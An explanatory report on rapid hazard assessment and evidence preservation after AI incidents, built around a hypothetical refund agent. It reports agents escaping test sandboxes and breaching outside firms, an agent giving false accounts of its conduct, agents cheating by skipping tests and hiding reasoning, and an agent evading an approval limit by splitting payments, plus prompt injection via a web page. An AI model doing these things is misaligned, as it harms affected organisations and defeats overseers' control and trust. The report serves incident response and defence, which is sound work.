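# Rapid hazard assessment after incidents caused by AI systems

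## What responders need to find out after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaches limits that people set to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Rapid hazard assessment means finding out, in the first hours and days afterwards, what could cause further harm, whom it could reach and how bad it could be. Responders, the people who do this, may work for the company that developed the model, the business that deployed it, an outside evaluator, a government body or an organisation that the system has harmed. They seldom have all the facts when they must decide what to do.

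Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it act as well as answer, to reply to customers' emails and issue refunds. One morning the finance team finds that the agent has paid several hundred refunds overnight to people who had returned nothing. The model may have misread a change in the returns policy, someone may have found wording that makes it pay, or last week's software update may have removed a limit. Each cause needs a different repair, and emails keep arriving while the retailer investigates. If the fault is in the model, every other business that runs the same model may have it too.

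The retailer needs answers to five questions.

- What can cause more harm? At this point it has three candidates, and the true cause may be a fourth.
- Is it still active? Switching off the agent stops its payments. It does nothing about a trick phrase that fraudsters are already passing around.
- Who and what is exposed? That means this retailer's accounts, its customers, and possibly other companies' customers.
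- How bad could it get? The refunds are the damage so far. The worst case depends on what else the agent can reach, such as stored bank details.
- How sure is each answer, and what would change it?

Fire crews and epidemiologists ask much the same questions as responders to AI incidents, and they have had far longer to work out how to answer them quickly.

### How rapid assessment works for chemicals and disease

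In a hazardous-materials emergency, responders mainly need to identify the substance. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for medical and emergency crews, they look up its name or UN identification number in a printed guidebook, which gives the number of the response guide to follow. A crew that identifies styrene (UN 2055) in a tank, for example, doesn't have to work out what styrene does or how to handle it, because others did that long ago.

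When a substance has no label, responders have to test it with instruments. The result is less certain than a label, and greater certainty takes longer. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, lists gas chromatography and mass spectrometry devices among the equipment of the most capable teams, but cautions that field devices are less sensitive than laboratory equipment and recognise fewer chemicals. FEMA also notes that a laboratory can identify a wider range, but probably not as fast as an acute emergency requires. Some portable devices are promoted as able to identify an unknown powder at the push of a button. Domestic Preparedness, a journal for emergency managers, warns that such claims mean little without the conditions under which the device works.

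The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure for harder cases, in which people are falling ill and nobody yet knows why. Its manual *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012), written mainly for national health departments, divides the work into three parts. Hazard assessment, in WHO's narrow sense, means listing everything that could be causing the event, reviewing what is already known about each candidate, and ranking the candidates by likelihood, as a doctor does in a differential diagnosis. The list is longer when the first reports are vague. Exposure assessment means estimating how many people have been exposed to the hazard and how many of them are susceptible, which depends on how it spreads and, for some toxins, on the dose. Context assessment covers whatever else raises or lowers the risk, such as climate, nutrition and the state of local clinics. WHO warns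 that people with scientific training tend to concentrate on identifying the hazard and may overlook the context. Teams usually work on all three parts at once and then combine likelihood and consequences into an overall level of risk.

In one of the manual's examples, which resembles an AI incident, clusters of people living with HIV suddenly stop responding to treatment. Possible causes include a secondary infection, drug resistance, counterfeit or expired medicine, and patients who share their pills or do not take them as prescribed. The drug itself may be good. In the retailer's case, too, the harm appears at the end of a chain, and the fault may lie in the model, its inputs, or the arrangements around it.

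Two of WHO's practices are worth copying. Its teams rank the urgent questions, leave the rest for later or for others, and decide in advance how often to revise the assessment. They also record their confidence on a scale from very low to very high, with reasons. For example, WHO gives a medium-to-high rating to detailed first-hand reports from clinicians that are backed by historical records and published research, and contrasts them with a single unconfirmed newspaper article.

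WHO has since separated quick assessments from deeper ones. Its *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* describes a method for early assessment across five domains (whether the hazard is high-threat, exposure, severity, potential spread, and the capacity to cope). The method ties the result to immediate actions that officials chose beforehand, and in urgent cases they may use it before they have fully verified the event. WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026) is for deeper assessment of potentially serious events for which no standard procedure prescribes a response. Most AI incidents would currently fall into this second category, because responders have no standard procedures for events such as an AI agent paying strangers.

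### What changes when the hazard involves a model

A ranked list of causes, separate estimates of exposure and context, a written level of confidence and a date for the next revision would be as useful to the retailer as they are to a health ministry. But the health ministry's approach also assumes that the hazard has stable properties and a location, and that someone can take a sample of it. This assumption applies poorly to AI incidents.

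A model is a set of numbers (its weights), and a provider can run many copies of it at once for different customers. An AI incident is therefore more like a contaminated medicine than a chemical spill. In WHO's example, when a cluster of children's deaths leads investigators to a painkiller syrup containing diethylene glycol, they first ask whether anyone sells the product abroad, formally or informally. Responders to an AI incident likewise have to find out where else the model is running. They also have to find out what each copy can access, because copies of a model, unlike bottles of the syrup, can pose different hazards depending on what they are connected to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out that isolating a single host computer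 may not stop even one agent if it has access to several tools and connected services.

Repeating the event is also harder. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks among them at random. Two runs from an identical start can diverge in the first sentence and, if the model is an agent, end in different actions. The workshop's participants counted this among the obstacles to forensic work. Because of this randomness, failing to reproduce a behaviour is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. If a behaviour occurs in one run in a thousand, a hundred repetitions will miss it about nine times in ten, while a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about a thousand cases of it.

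A model may behave differently in a test than in live use because its output depends on its input, and test inputs often differ from live ones. Styrene, by contrast, reacts the same way in the laboratory as on the road, given the same temperature and pressure. In a test of a model, for example, the task may be tidier, the customers may have obviously fake names, or the instructions may mention a simulation. Such cues can make the model behave better or worse. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes an incident during testing in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines on the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The harm to outside systems was real, but what the models did there is an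 unreliable guide to what they would have done if their instructions had described the systems as real.

If someone has kept the model's weights and the records, responders can run the same model in isolation, from the same starting conditions, as often as they like. Epidemiologists don't have this advantage, because they can't restart an outbreak to see whether a quarantine would have contained it.

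### How the same model can be harmless or dangerous

A nerve agent is dangerous to anyone who breathes it, but the harm an AI model can do depends on its surroundings. On a disconnected disk, for example, it hurts nobody. Five terms distinguish the possibilities, and the retailer's model can illustrate all of them.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools. In a plain chat window, the worst the retailer's model can do to the accounts is falsely claim that it has sent a refund. If the harness connects it to the payment system, the model can send the refund by issuing a command. If the harness also gives it memory, text from one fraudulent email may influence how the agent treats the next hundred customers.

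*Capability* is what a model can do with given tools and resources when someone draws out its best performance. If a human must approve refunds above $100, a model may be unable to get around that rule in a single short exchange. With more time and a tool for running code, the same model, with unchanged weights, might be capable of splitting a $900 refund into ten payments of $90.

*Propensity* is how often a model does something in given conditions, with or without a prompt to do it. Suppose this model pays an unjustified refund once in every 10,000 conversations. A shop with 200 conversations a day would make one wrong payment about every seven weeks, and a clerk would probably dismiss it as a one-off mistake. A marketplace with 500,000 conversations a day would make fifty wrong payments every day. The shop and the marketplace differ in *exposure*, meaning the people, systems and data that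 the hazard can reach.

The $100 rule is a *safeguard*, a measure that blocks or limits harm. Other safeguards include refusals by the model, filters on its outputs and limits on its access. If an engineer accidentally switches the rule off, tests of the model alone will not detect the change, but the possible loss from one conversation will rise from $100 to the account's full balance.

What responders should examine first depends on whether someone is steering the model towards harm. If a fraudster is trying thousands of phrasings, the model's usual behaviour with honest customers is a poor guide, so responders should look at what the model can do and what safeguards would stop it. Without an adversary, the model's propensity to cause harm matters much more, because a small shop may be able to tolerate the risk of a harmful action that the model could take but almost never does.

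In this report, a *hazard* is any property or condition, in the model or around it, that can cause further harm. The missing $100 rule is a hazard, and so is a disposition to pay whoever sounds angriest. *Hazard assessment* covers the hazard, those exposed to it and the possible severity, which is broader than the first part of WHO's procedure. Others use these terms differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applies "AI hazard" to an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to what this report calls a near miss. Sean McGregor, in slides about the AI Incident Database, grouped hazards with accidents, failures and malfunctions under unintentional harms. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), produced from an international roundtable, lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of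 "AI incident" among its main findings. Two organisations that compare their counts of hazards may therefore be counting different things.

### Why cyber incident response falls short

Many organisations that deploy AI already have a procedure for emergencies in their computer systems, and NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is a standard American reference for it. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition from US statute. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or one that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The publication gives seven examples, including ransomware, phishing and a compromised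 software vendor, and all seven involve an attacker.

The definition's wording on policies is broad enough to cover an agent that breaks its operator's rules, so the problem also lies in what a response team looks for. The retailer's agent may have used valid credentials to do something it was permitted to do, but for the wrong people. There may be no intruder or malware, and every system may be running and intact. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, similarly concludes from NIST's work that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

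At a workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST staff proposed two categories of AI incident (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In one, the AI system is the object, and someone steals the model, poisons its data or plants instructions in what it reads (prompt injection). In the other, the AI system is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction causes the harm. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm, and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

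The categories can overlap in a single event. A planted instruction makes the retailer's agent a victim, and the agent then does the damage. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) added in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI can act as a deceiver or a force-multiplier for an attacker or a defender, and that in some incidents only the attacker uses it. He also asked the participants which real incidents should motivate new guidance.

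NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, concludes in a passage quoted by MeriTalk that existing procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. One reason participants gave is that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Another is that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants also said, as ExecutiveGov reports, that a model provider, cloud company or reseller may hold the technical records and the means of repair, so the organisation with the problem has to ask for them.

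Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately handle decisions made for reasons nobody can observe. Organisations may then fail to understand how far an incident extends, and may suspend far more than they need to. The retailer cannot tell which of its agents is faulty, so it shuts down all of them, including the one that warns customers about recalled products. This may be the right decision for an hour, but keeping them all off for a week would be harmful.

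NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B would be the most relevant to a business whose agent has malfunctioned with no sign of an attacker. NIST also intends to examine its guidance on logs (SP 800-92) and on sharing information (SP 800-150), and to set up a standing community of people who manage AI incidents. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines.

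### The US practices of October 2026

Guidance for developers' own training and testing came sooner. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the term in the order means whatever already counts as AI under federal law, so it does not imply a machine that outperforms people.

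The practices are voluntary and cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's emphasis on "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The agencies say the practices can also apply to deployers. A law firm's analysis in National Law Review notes that the agencies expressly do not offer the practices as legal or compliance guidance, but predicts that they will still become a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

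The agencies' definitions may be their most useful contribution to an assessment. In a *control incident*, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A *control near miss* is an occurrence that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. The agencies' examples extend beyond computing to unauthorised movements of physical machinery, messages to outsiders and financial transactions.

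The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. If the retailer's agent bypassed its approval limit without being prompted, the refunds may count as a control incident. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an email, the agencies treat the payments as instructed and therefore outside the definition. If the model misread the returns policy, it may have caused a loss without breaching any control. The finance team sees the same missing money in all three cases. Responders need an assessment to learn whether an action was uninstructed, and they often find out late, so they cannot use the definition to decide in the first hour which procedure to follow.

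TechRadar's contributor objects to the scope on other grounds. According to the contributor, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The practices are not addressed to these outside parties. The layers they tell operators to monitor (model, harness, host and network) also leave out credentials and access tokens, which deployed agents use for most of their actions. Mitiga sells security services, and the contributor's higher estimate of more than 80 cases is a personal tally, so the numbers need some caution. The complaint about victims is also partly overstated, since the practices do ask developers to notify organisations their agents compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with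 those organisations' responders. But an affected organisation then has to wait for the developer, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there.

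## Preserving evidence and writing the first account

Organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar's contributor. An organisation that learns of a breach on day 84 has less than a week to save the records of how it began. Some find out even later. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026. The retailer with the refund agent finds out the next morning, but some of its evidence is lost when the agent stops running.

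A reasonable order for the first hours is:

1. Put one person in charge and start a written timeline, with a time and an author for every entry.
2. Stop the harm that is happening now with the narrowest measure that will do it. For the retailer, this means disabling the agent's login to the payment system.
3. Capture whatever will vanish when the agent stops, mainly its memory and the contents of the machine it runs on.
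4. Suspend software updates, model upgrades and automatic deletion.
5. Copy the records to storage that the agent cannot alter.
6. Ask the model provider, the cloud host and the owners of connected services to keep their records too.
7. Write a first account and set a time for the next one.

The person in charge needs the authority to take an AI system offline. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, assigns this authority in advance in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Under the framework, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the lawyers advise. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says a team should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause.

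### What to freeze and why

Saving only the model isn't enough, because an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data and setting, as Carnegie Mellon University (2026) noted at NIST's May workshop.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two chatbot incidents with different causes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. A month later, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users saw a chatbot behaving oddly in both cases, so responders can only tell whether the model or the system prompt was at fault if someone has kept dated copies of both.

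| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, with its weights or checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | Whether the model changed, and whether anyone can run it again | Provider |
| System prompt | Whether the instructions caused or allowed the behaviour | Deployer |
| Harness code and configuration | Whether a limit or filter failed | Deployer or agent vendor |
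| Tools, permissions and credentials | What the agent could have done, and on whose authority | Deployer and owners of connected services |
| Sampling settings | How much the output varies at random between runs | Deployer, or provider if it sets the defaults |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the agent read a planted instruction or an outdated policy | Deployer, if the harness saved them |
| Agent memory | Whether one conversation influenced later ones | Deployer or agent vendor |
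| Transcripts, including tool results and errors | What happened, in what order | Deployer and, for a limited time, provider |
| Refused and blocked actions | What else the agent tried, and which safeguards worked | Whoever runs the safeguard |
| Network logs | Which other systems the agent contacted | Deployer and cloud host |
| Identity logs | Which account signed in or used a credential, and when | Deployer and owners of connected services |

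Some of these items are easy to save in a useless form. For example, a saved model name may not identify the version that was running, because providers often let customers request a model by a general name and later point that name at a newer version. The retailer's configuration file can be identical on Friday and Monday even though the model has changed.

Transcripts can also be misleading. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness may cut or summarise the oldest part. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, lists this as a common point where agents go wrong, because it can remove a safety rule. The saved chat would still show the rule at the top, although the model no longer received it. Responders therefore need the exact text that the harness sent to the model at each step. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) explains that the harness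 is the natural place to record this text, since it handles every input before the model does and every tool call before it takes effect.

The results of tool calls matter as much as the calls themselves. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history but sometimes hits a limit on the number of requests and gives generic advice instead. An investigator who saw only the agent's replies would probably blame the model, but the error message from the order system would show that the request limit was the cause.

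Logs of completed actions leave out what an AI agent tried but failed to do. If a retailer's approval system rejected a $900 refund seconds before its agent made ten payments of $90, the rejection is the best evidence that the agent was getting around the approval rule.

SC Media also asks for a record of delegation, because the name on a credential doesn't show who authorised an action when agents pass work to other agents or share an account. It suggests testing this by picking any credential in use and checking whether the system can trace it back to a person within two minutes.

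Developers can preserve more evidence than deployers. The fifth practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers evidence from training and testing. According to National Law Review's summary, developers should preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them. They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning. Developers can use the intermediate checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared during training.

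NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, but a retailer that rents access to a model has no weights to preserve. It can instead record the exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available.

Detailed records also let developers test new safeguards against past incidents. After its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what the attack looked like, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would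 detect the next attack.

### What disappears first

An agent's working memory is lost when its process stops. Its stored notes may survive, but the agent can overwrite them while it runs. Many agents run in containers, which are temporary, isolated environments that the host deletes when the task ends, along with any files and logs inside. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, partly to prevent unauthorised coordination between agents. The recommendation is sensible, but following it destroys evidence unless the logs are first copied elsewhere.

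Retrieved documents can change within hours. If the retailer's agent read the returns policy from a web page, a link to the page is poor evidence because a colleague may correct the policy as soon as news of the incident spreads. Detailed network records can disappear just as quickly. SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* describes an invented scenario in which an automated system isolates part of a company's network. Six hours later, the reviewers cannot find out why because the raw traffic records and the model's score are gone.

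The provider also keeps its copy of the transcripts for a limited time. Darinor reports that the limit is 30 days under OpenAI's default terms for business access, and zero for customers whose contracts rule out retention. Darinor is a small blog and terms change, so the retailer should check its own contract, preferably before an incident.

When a vendor hosts the agent, TechRadar's contributor notes, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the audit logs of the systems on which it acted. If the agent issues refunds for a retailer, for example, the vendor can see that it sent a refund command, and the retailer can see where the money went. The retailer should therefore send the vendor a preservation request on the first day, with its account number, the period in question, the model version and any request numbers from its own logs. The request should ask the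 vendor to suspend deletion at once, even if the two companies need weeks to agree on what to share.

Organisations that never used the agent are in a worse position, because they may have no contract with its developer. In a readiness checklist, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches their systems, including whom to call and what to request.

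### How to stop an agent without losing its state

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, but letting it run can cause more harm. Responders can take a snapshot of the agent and then stop it, cut its network access but leave it running, or stop it at once.

A snapshot is a copy of a machine's memory and disk at one moment. Taking one before stopping the agent preserves the most evidence, including unfinished work and temporary files. But the agent can keep acting in the meantime, and SC Media warns that agents can make hundreds of calls to other systems within seconds. If the responders control the machine, they can often pause it first, which halts the agent and keeps the machine's memory intact. Taking the snapshot then has little downside beyond a delay of a few minutes. However, pausing one machine doesn't cancel payments the agent has already submitted, and a customer usually can't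 pause a vendor's machine.

Cutting the network and leaving the agent running works best when the model is on the same isolated machines, as in a developer's test environment. Responders can then watch what the agent tries next. The retailer's agent reaches its model over the internet, so cutting the network would also disconnect the agent from its model. The harness would then probably fill the logs with errors and might overwrite the memory that responders want to keep. The cut may also leave some of the agent's services connected.

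Stopping an agent immediately makes sense when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when nobody knows what the agent can reach. But stopping it destroys any evidence that exists only in the running process. This is almost nothing for a simple chatbot that reloads the saved conversation for every message, but for an agent twelve hours into a task, it may be most of the evidence that would explain what the agent did.

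Published guidance tends to recommend stopping the harm first. Microsoft puts containment before investigation. CoSAI suggests disabling tools, limiting traffic, going back to an earlier model or swapping in a "safe snapshot" (a trusted version). Responders who follow this advice should copy the faulty version before they replace it.

The US agencies go further and ask developers to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that their shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. An automatic shutdown leaves no time to take a snapshot by hand, so the shutdown routine must take one or the important records must already be on another machine. With good logging, stopping early therefore loses less evidence.

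The retailer should probably disable the payment login, pause the machine, take the snapshot and then stop the agent. If pausing takes more than a few minutes, the retailer should stop the agent without waiting for the pause. It should also disable the agent's accounts rather than delete them, because deletion may erase the record of what they could access. TechRadar's contributor adds that killing the process is not enough while its access tokens remain valid.

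Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree before an incident, covering what they can isolate without breaking production systems and the consequences of doing nothing.

### Why the agent's own account needs checking

Someone will probably ask the agent what happened. Its answer may contain useful leads, but responders should treat it as an unverified claim. A language model produces a plausible reply from the text it has been given, which may not include a record of the earlier run. The reply can also be false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed a case from its own offices in which an agent gave its user a false account of its conduct. It is better to question a copy of the agent than the original, because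 every question adds to the context and memory that responders are trying to preserve.

SC Media recommends that responders rely on a "decision trace", which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. It considers summaries of the model's reasoning a useful supplement, but not authoritative evidence of intent, because nobody has verified that they match the actual computation. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning seems more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite the same research's finding that penalising models for such reasoning can teach them to hide the behaviour.

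The most useful check is a record that the agent had no part in writing. If the retailer's agent told a customer that a parcel had arrived, the warehouse's scanner log can show whether it had, and the payment processor's ledger shows each refund regardless of what the agent reported. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check with models from a different family than the model that caused the incident. A model from the same family might make the same mistakes.

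For the same reason, the agent's login should not have permission to change or delete its own logs. The harness can send each entry to a separate account that accepts new entries but no edits. Responders can then compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and store the hashes elsewhere. The SANS Institute's checklist includes a question about whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. A company that starts computing hashes after the incident can prove only that the files haven't changed since it computed them.

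### How privacy limits the record

Thorough logs of a customer-service agent contain names, addresses, complaints and sometimes medical or financial details. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop identified a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Microsoft expects organisations to compromise on both and wants them to decide how before an incident. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' evidence practice with their own deletion schedules and duties to minimise personal data before an incident occurs.

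As a compromise, the retailer could keep model versions, settings, tool names and times for a year, since these contain little personal data, and full conversations for 30 days. When it declares an incident, it would stop deleting records from the affected period only, restrict access to a few named people and log each time someone opens a file. Some conversations will already have been deleted if an incident goes unnoticed for more than a month. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to detect a fabricated tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar.

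An organization can keep a record without publishing it. Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and show to investigators on request. Investigators could then read an agent's reasoning or browsing history, which public incident databases usually lack, without exposing the customer.

### What to put in the first report

People tend to trust the first written explanation more than the evidence justifies. Suppose one of the retailer's engineers remembers that Thursday's software update changed the approval rule, and writes "looks like the update" in the team chat. A manager repeats this to the directors without the "looks like". By noon everyone is calling the case the "refund limit bug", and the engineers are collecting records about the update, but nobody is saving the customers' emails. The engineers restore the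 limit and restart the agent. But most of the refunds were for less than $100 and never needed approval, so the missing limit can't explain them. If a fraudster's trick phrase caused them, the refunds will start again that night.

Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone interprets it, so that a preferred explanation doesn't become the official account. The post is one author's early proposal for AI developers, published to attract criticism, but it argues persuasively that the developer has both the fastest access to the evidence and the strongest commercial and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story. Like WHO's teams, Xiyue would rank the competing explanations and record levels of confidence. The preliminary report should also separate observations from inferences, list the missing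 evidence and record disagreements. The developer should not certify its own account as final.

This fits on a single page. The retailer's first report, with invented figures, could look like this:

- Report 1, Monday 09:40, by the incident lead. Next report at 13:00.
- Observed: between 01:12 and 06:47 the agent issued 412 refunds, worth $37,600, to customers with no recorded return (source: payment ledger and warehouse log).
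- Observed: 61 of the refunds exceeded $100, and the approval system has no approval for any of them.
- Observed: in all 20 transcripts read so far, the agent told the customer that a return had arrived.
- Inferred, high confidence: the approval rule was not working overnight. Thursday's update is a possible cause.
- Inferred, high confidence: the missing rule does not explain the other 351 refunds.
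- Possible explanations for those, most likely first: a trick phrase in customers' emails, a misread returns policy, a change in the model. One engineer would put the policy first.
- Unknown: whether the agent opened stored bank details, and whether other companies that use the model have the same problem.
- Done: payment login disabled 09:05, snapshot taken 09:14, agent stopped 09:16, preservation request sent to the provider 09:25.
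- Missing: container logs from before 03:00, and the provider's confirmation of the model version.

Each observation comes from a record that someone else can check. The third says only what the agent told customers, because the transcripts don't show whether it "believed" that the parcels had arrived. The report can also be the basis for messages to staff and customers. Microsoft says such messages should state what is known and what is under way.

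The cause may stay uncertain for much longer than a morning. When OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery, it wrote only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. The retailer should save each later report as a new version and leave the first unedited, so that later readers can see when a guess became a finding and what evidence changed it.

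## Finding where the hazard lies

The retailer's first report gives three possible explanations for the 351 small refunds: a trick phrase, a misread policy or a change in the model. To tell them apart quickly, the engineers should run the test whose result would differ most depending on which explanation is true.

Six sources of hazard are worth checking in almost any AI incident. Four explain why the system attempted something harmful: a user misused it on purpose, someone planted hostile text in what it reads, someone changed its prompt or harness, or the model itself is prone to do it. The other two, excessive access and failed safeguards, explain why the attempt succeeded. Several of the tests below use a replay, which is an isolated rerun of the model from the incident's recorded conditions.

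| Source | What it predicts | Quick test | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse by a user | Harm concentrated in a few accounts, often after failed attempts with similar wording | Group the harmful requests by account, device and wording | Block the accounts and the technique |
| Hostile text planted in the input | Harm in unrelated conversations where the agent read the same page, file or message | Replay without the text | Remove the text and stop the agent from reading that source |
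| Changed prompt or harness | A sudden start after a change, across all kinds of users | Run the old and new versions on the same inputs | Restore the old version |
| Excessive access | Harm in systems that the task never required | List what each credential permits and compare it with the task | Revoke the surplus access |
| Failed safeguard | Harmful attempts at the usual rate, but no blocks in the log | Send the safeguard a request that it should refuse | Keep the agent off until the safeguard works |
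| The model's own propensity | The same behaviour with clean inputs, in other harnesses and for other customers | Replay with clean inputs, then swap in a different model | Restrict or replace the model and alert its provider |

The retailer can start by checking the payment ledger, which takes minutes. If most of the refunds went to accounts opened in the same week, the retailer probably has a fraud problem. If they went to long-standing customers who had only asked about delivery times, customer fraud is unlikely, and the engineers should look for text planted in something the agent reads when it serves any customer, such as product reviews.

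Timing is useful evidence, but it's easy to read too much into it because companies change their software all the time. The retailer's update went in on Thursday and the refunds began early on Monday. If the ledger shows nothing unusual from Friday to Sunday, the update can't be the whole explanation. A sudden start doesn't rule out the model either, since the provider may have replaced it with a newer version over the weekend.

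An engineer can test a safeguard without running the model, for example by submitting a dummy refund of $101 to a copy of the approval system and checking whether it sends the request to a human. A pass shows only that the rule works now for that kind of request. The test wouldn't reveal that the agent can split a large refund into small ones.

To check access, responders need a list of everything the agent can use. Saul recommends cataloguing execution roles, API keys (the codes that let one program use another), service accounts, trust between services and delegation tokens. Excessive access doesn't explain why an agent tried to do something, but it's often the quickest problem to fix.

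The model's propensity is the hardest source to establish. Swapping in a different model gives more direct evidence than inferring propensity from a failure to find any other source. If the different model receives the same emails, instructions and tools and doesn't make the payment, something about the original model contributed to the incident. When a model misreads a returns policy, the source is its propensity if the policy was clear, or a changed prompt if someone had just rewritten the policy badly.

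### Testing for combined causes

Suppose the engineers suspect both Thursday's update and a phrase in some of the emails. They can replay the conversations under the old harness and the new one, with and without the phrase each time. If the agent overpays only under the new harness and only with the phrase, the incident needed both. Restoring the old harness or filtering out the phrase would stop the overpayments, but a team that tried only one of these fixes would probably report a single cause.

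In replays, responders should change one thing at a time so that they can tell which change affected the result. In the live service, they should close every route to harm they can at once, because a second cause may still be active. The retailer can restore the approval rule, filter the phrase and reduce the agent's access on the same morning, and find out later which of these it needed.

### How much a clean replay proves

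Suppose the engineers find a paragraph addressed to AI assistants on a supplier's web page that the agent read before it issued the refunds. They give a 50% chance that the paragraph caused the refunds and a 50% chance that the model has a propensity to issue them anyway. They delete the paragraph from the recorded input and run 20 replays, and the agent issues no unjustified refunds.

What this proves depends on how often the behaviour would recur under each explanation. With invented figures, say that it would recur in 1% of replays if the planted text was to blame, because of stray errors, and in 20% if the propensity was. The probability of 20 clean replays in a row is then:

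- 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, if the planted text was to blame
- 0.80²⁰, or about 0.012, if the propensity was to blame

Because the two explanations started out equally likely, the new probability of the propensity explanation is 0.0115 ÷ (0.0115 + 0.818), or about 1.4%. The engineers can reasonably concentrate on the planted text. With one recurrence in the 20 replays, the probability of the propensity explanation would have been about 26%, and with two, about 90%.

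Suppose instead that the propensity would show in only 2% of replays. The chance of 20 clean replays is then 0.98²⁰, or about 0.668, and the same calculation gives 0.668 ÷ (0.668 + 0.818), or about 45%. The engineers have run the same replays with the same result, but they know hardly more than when they started. The answer therefore depends heavily on the assumed recurrence rate, which takes many more runs to estimate.

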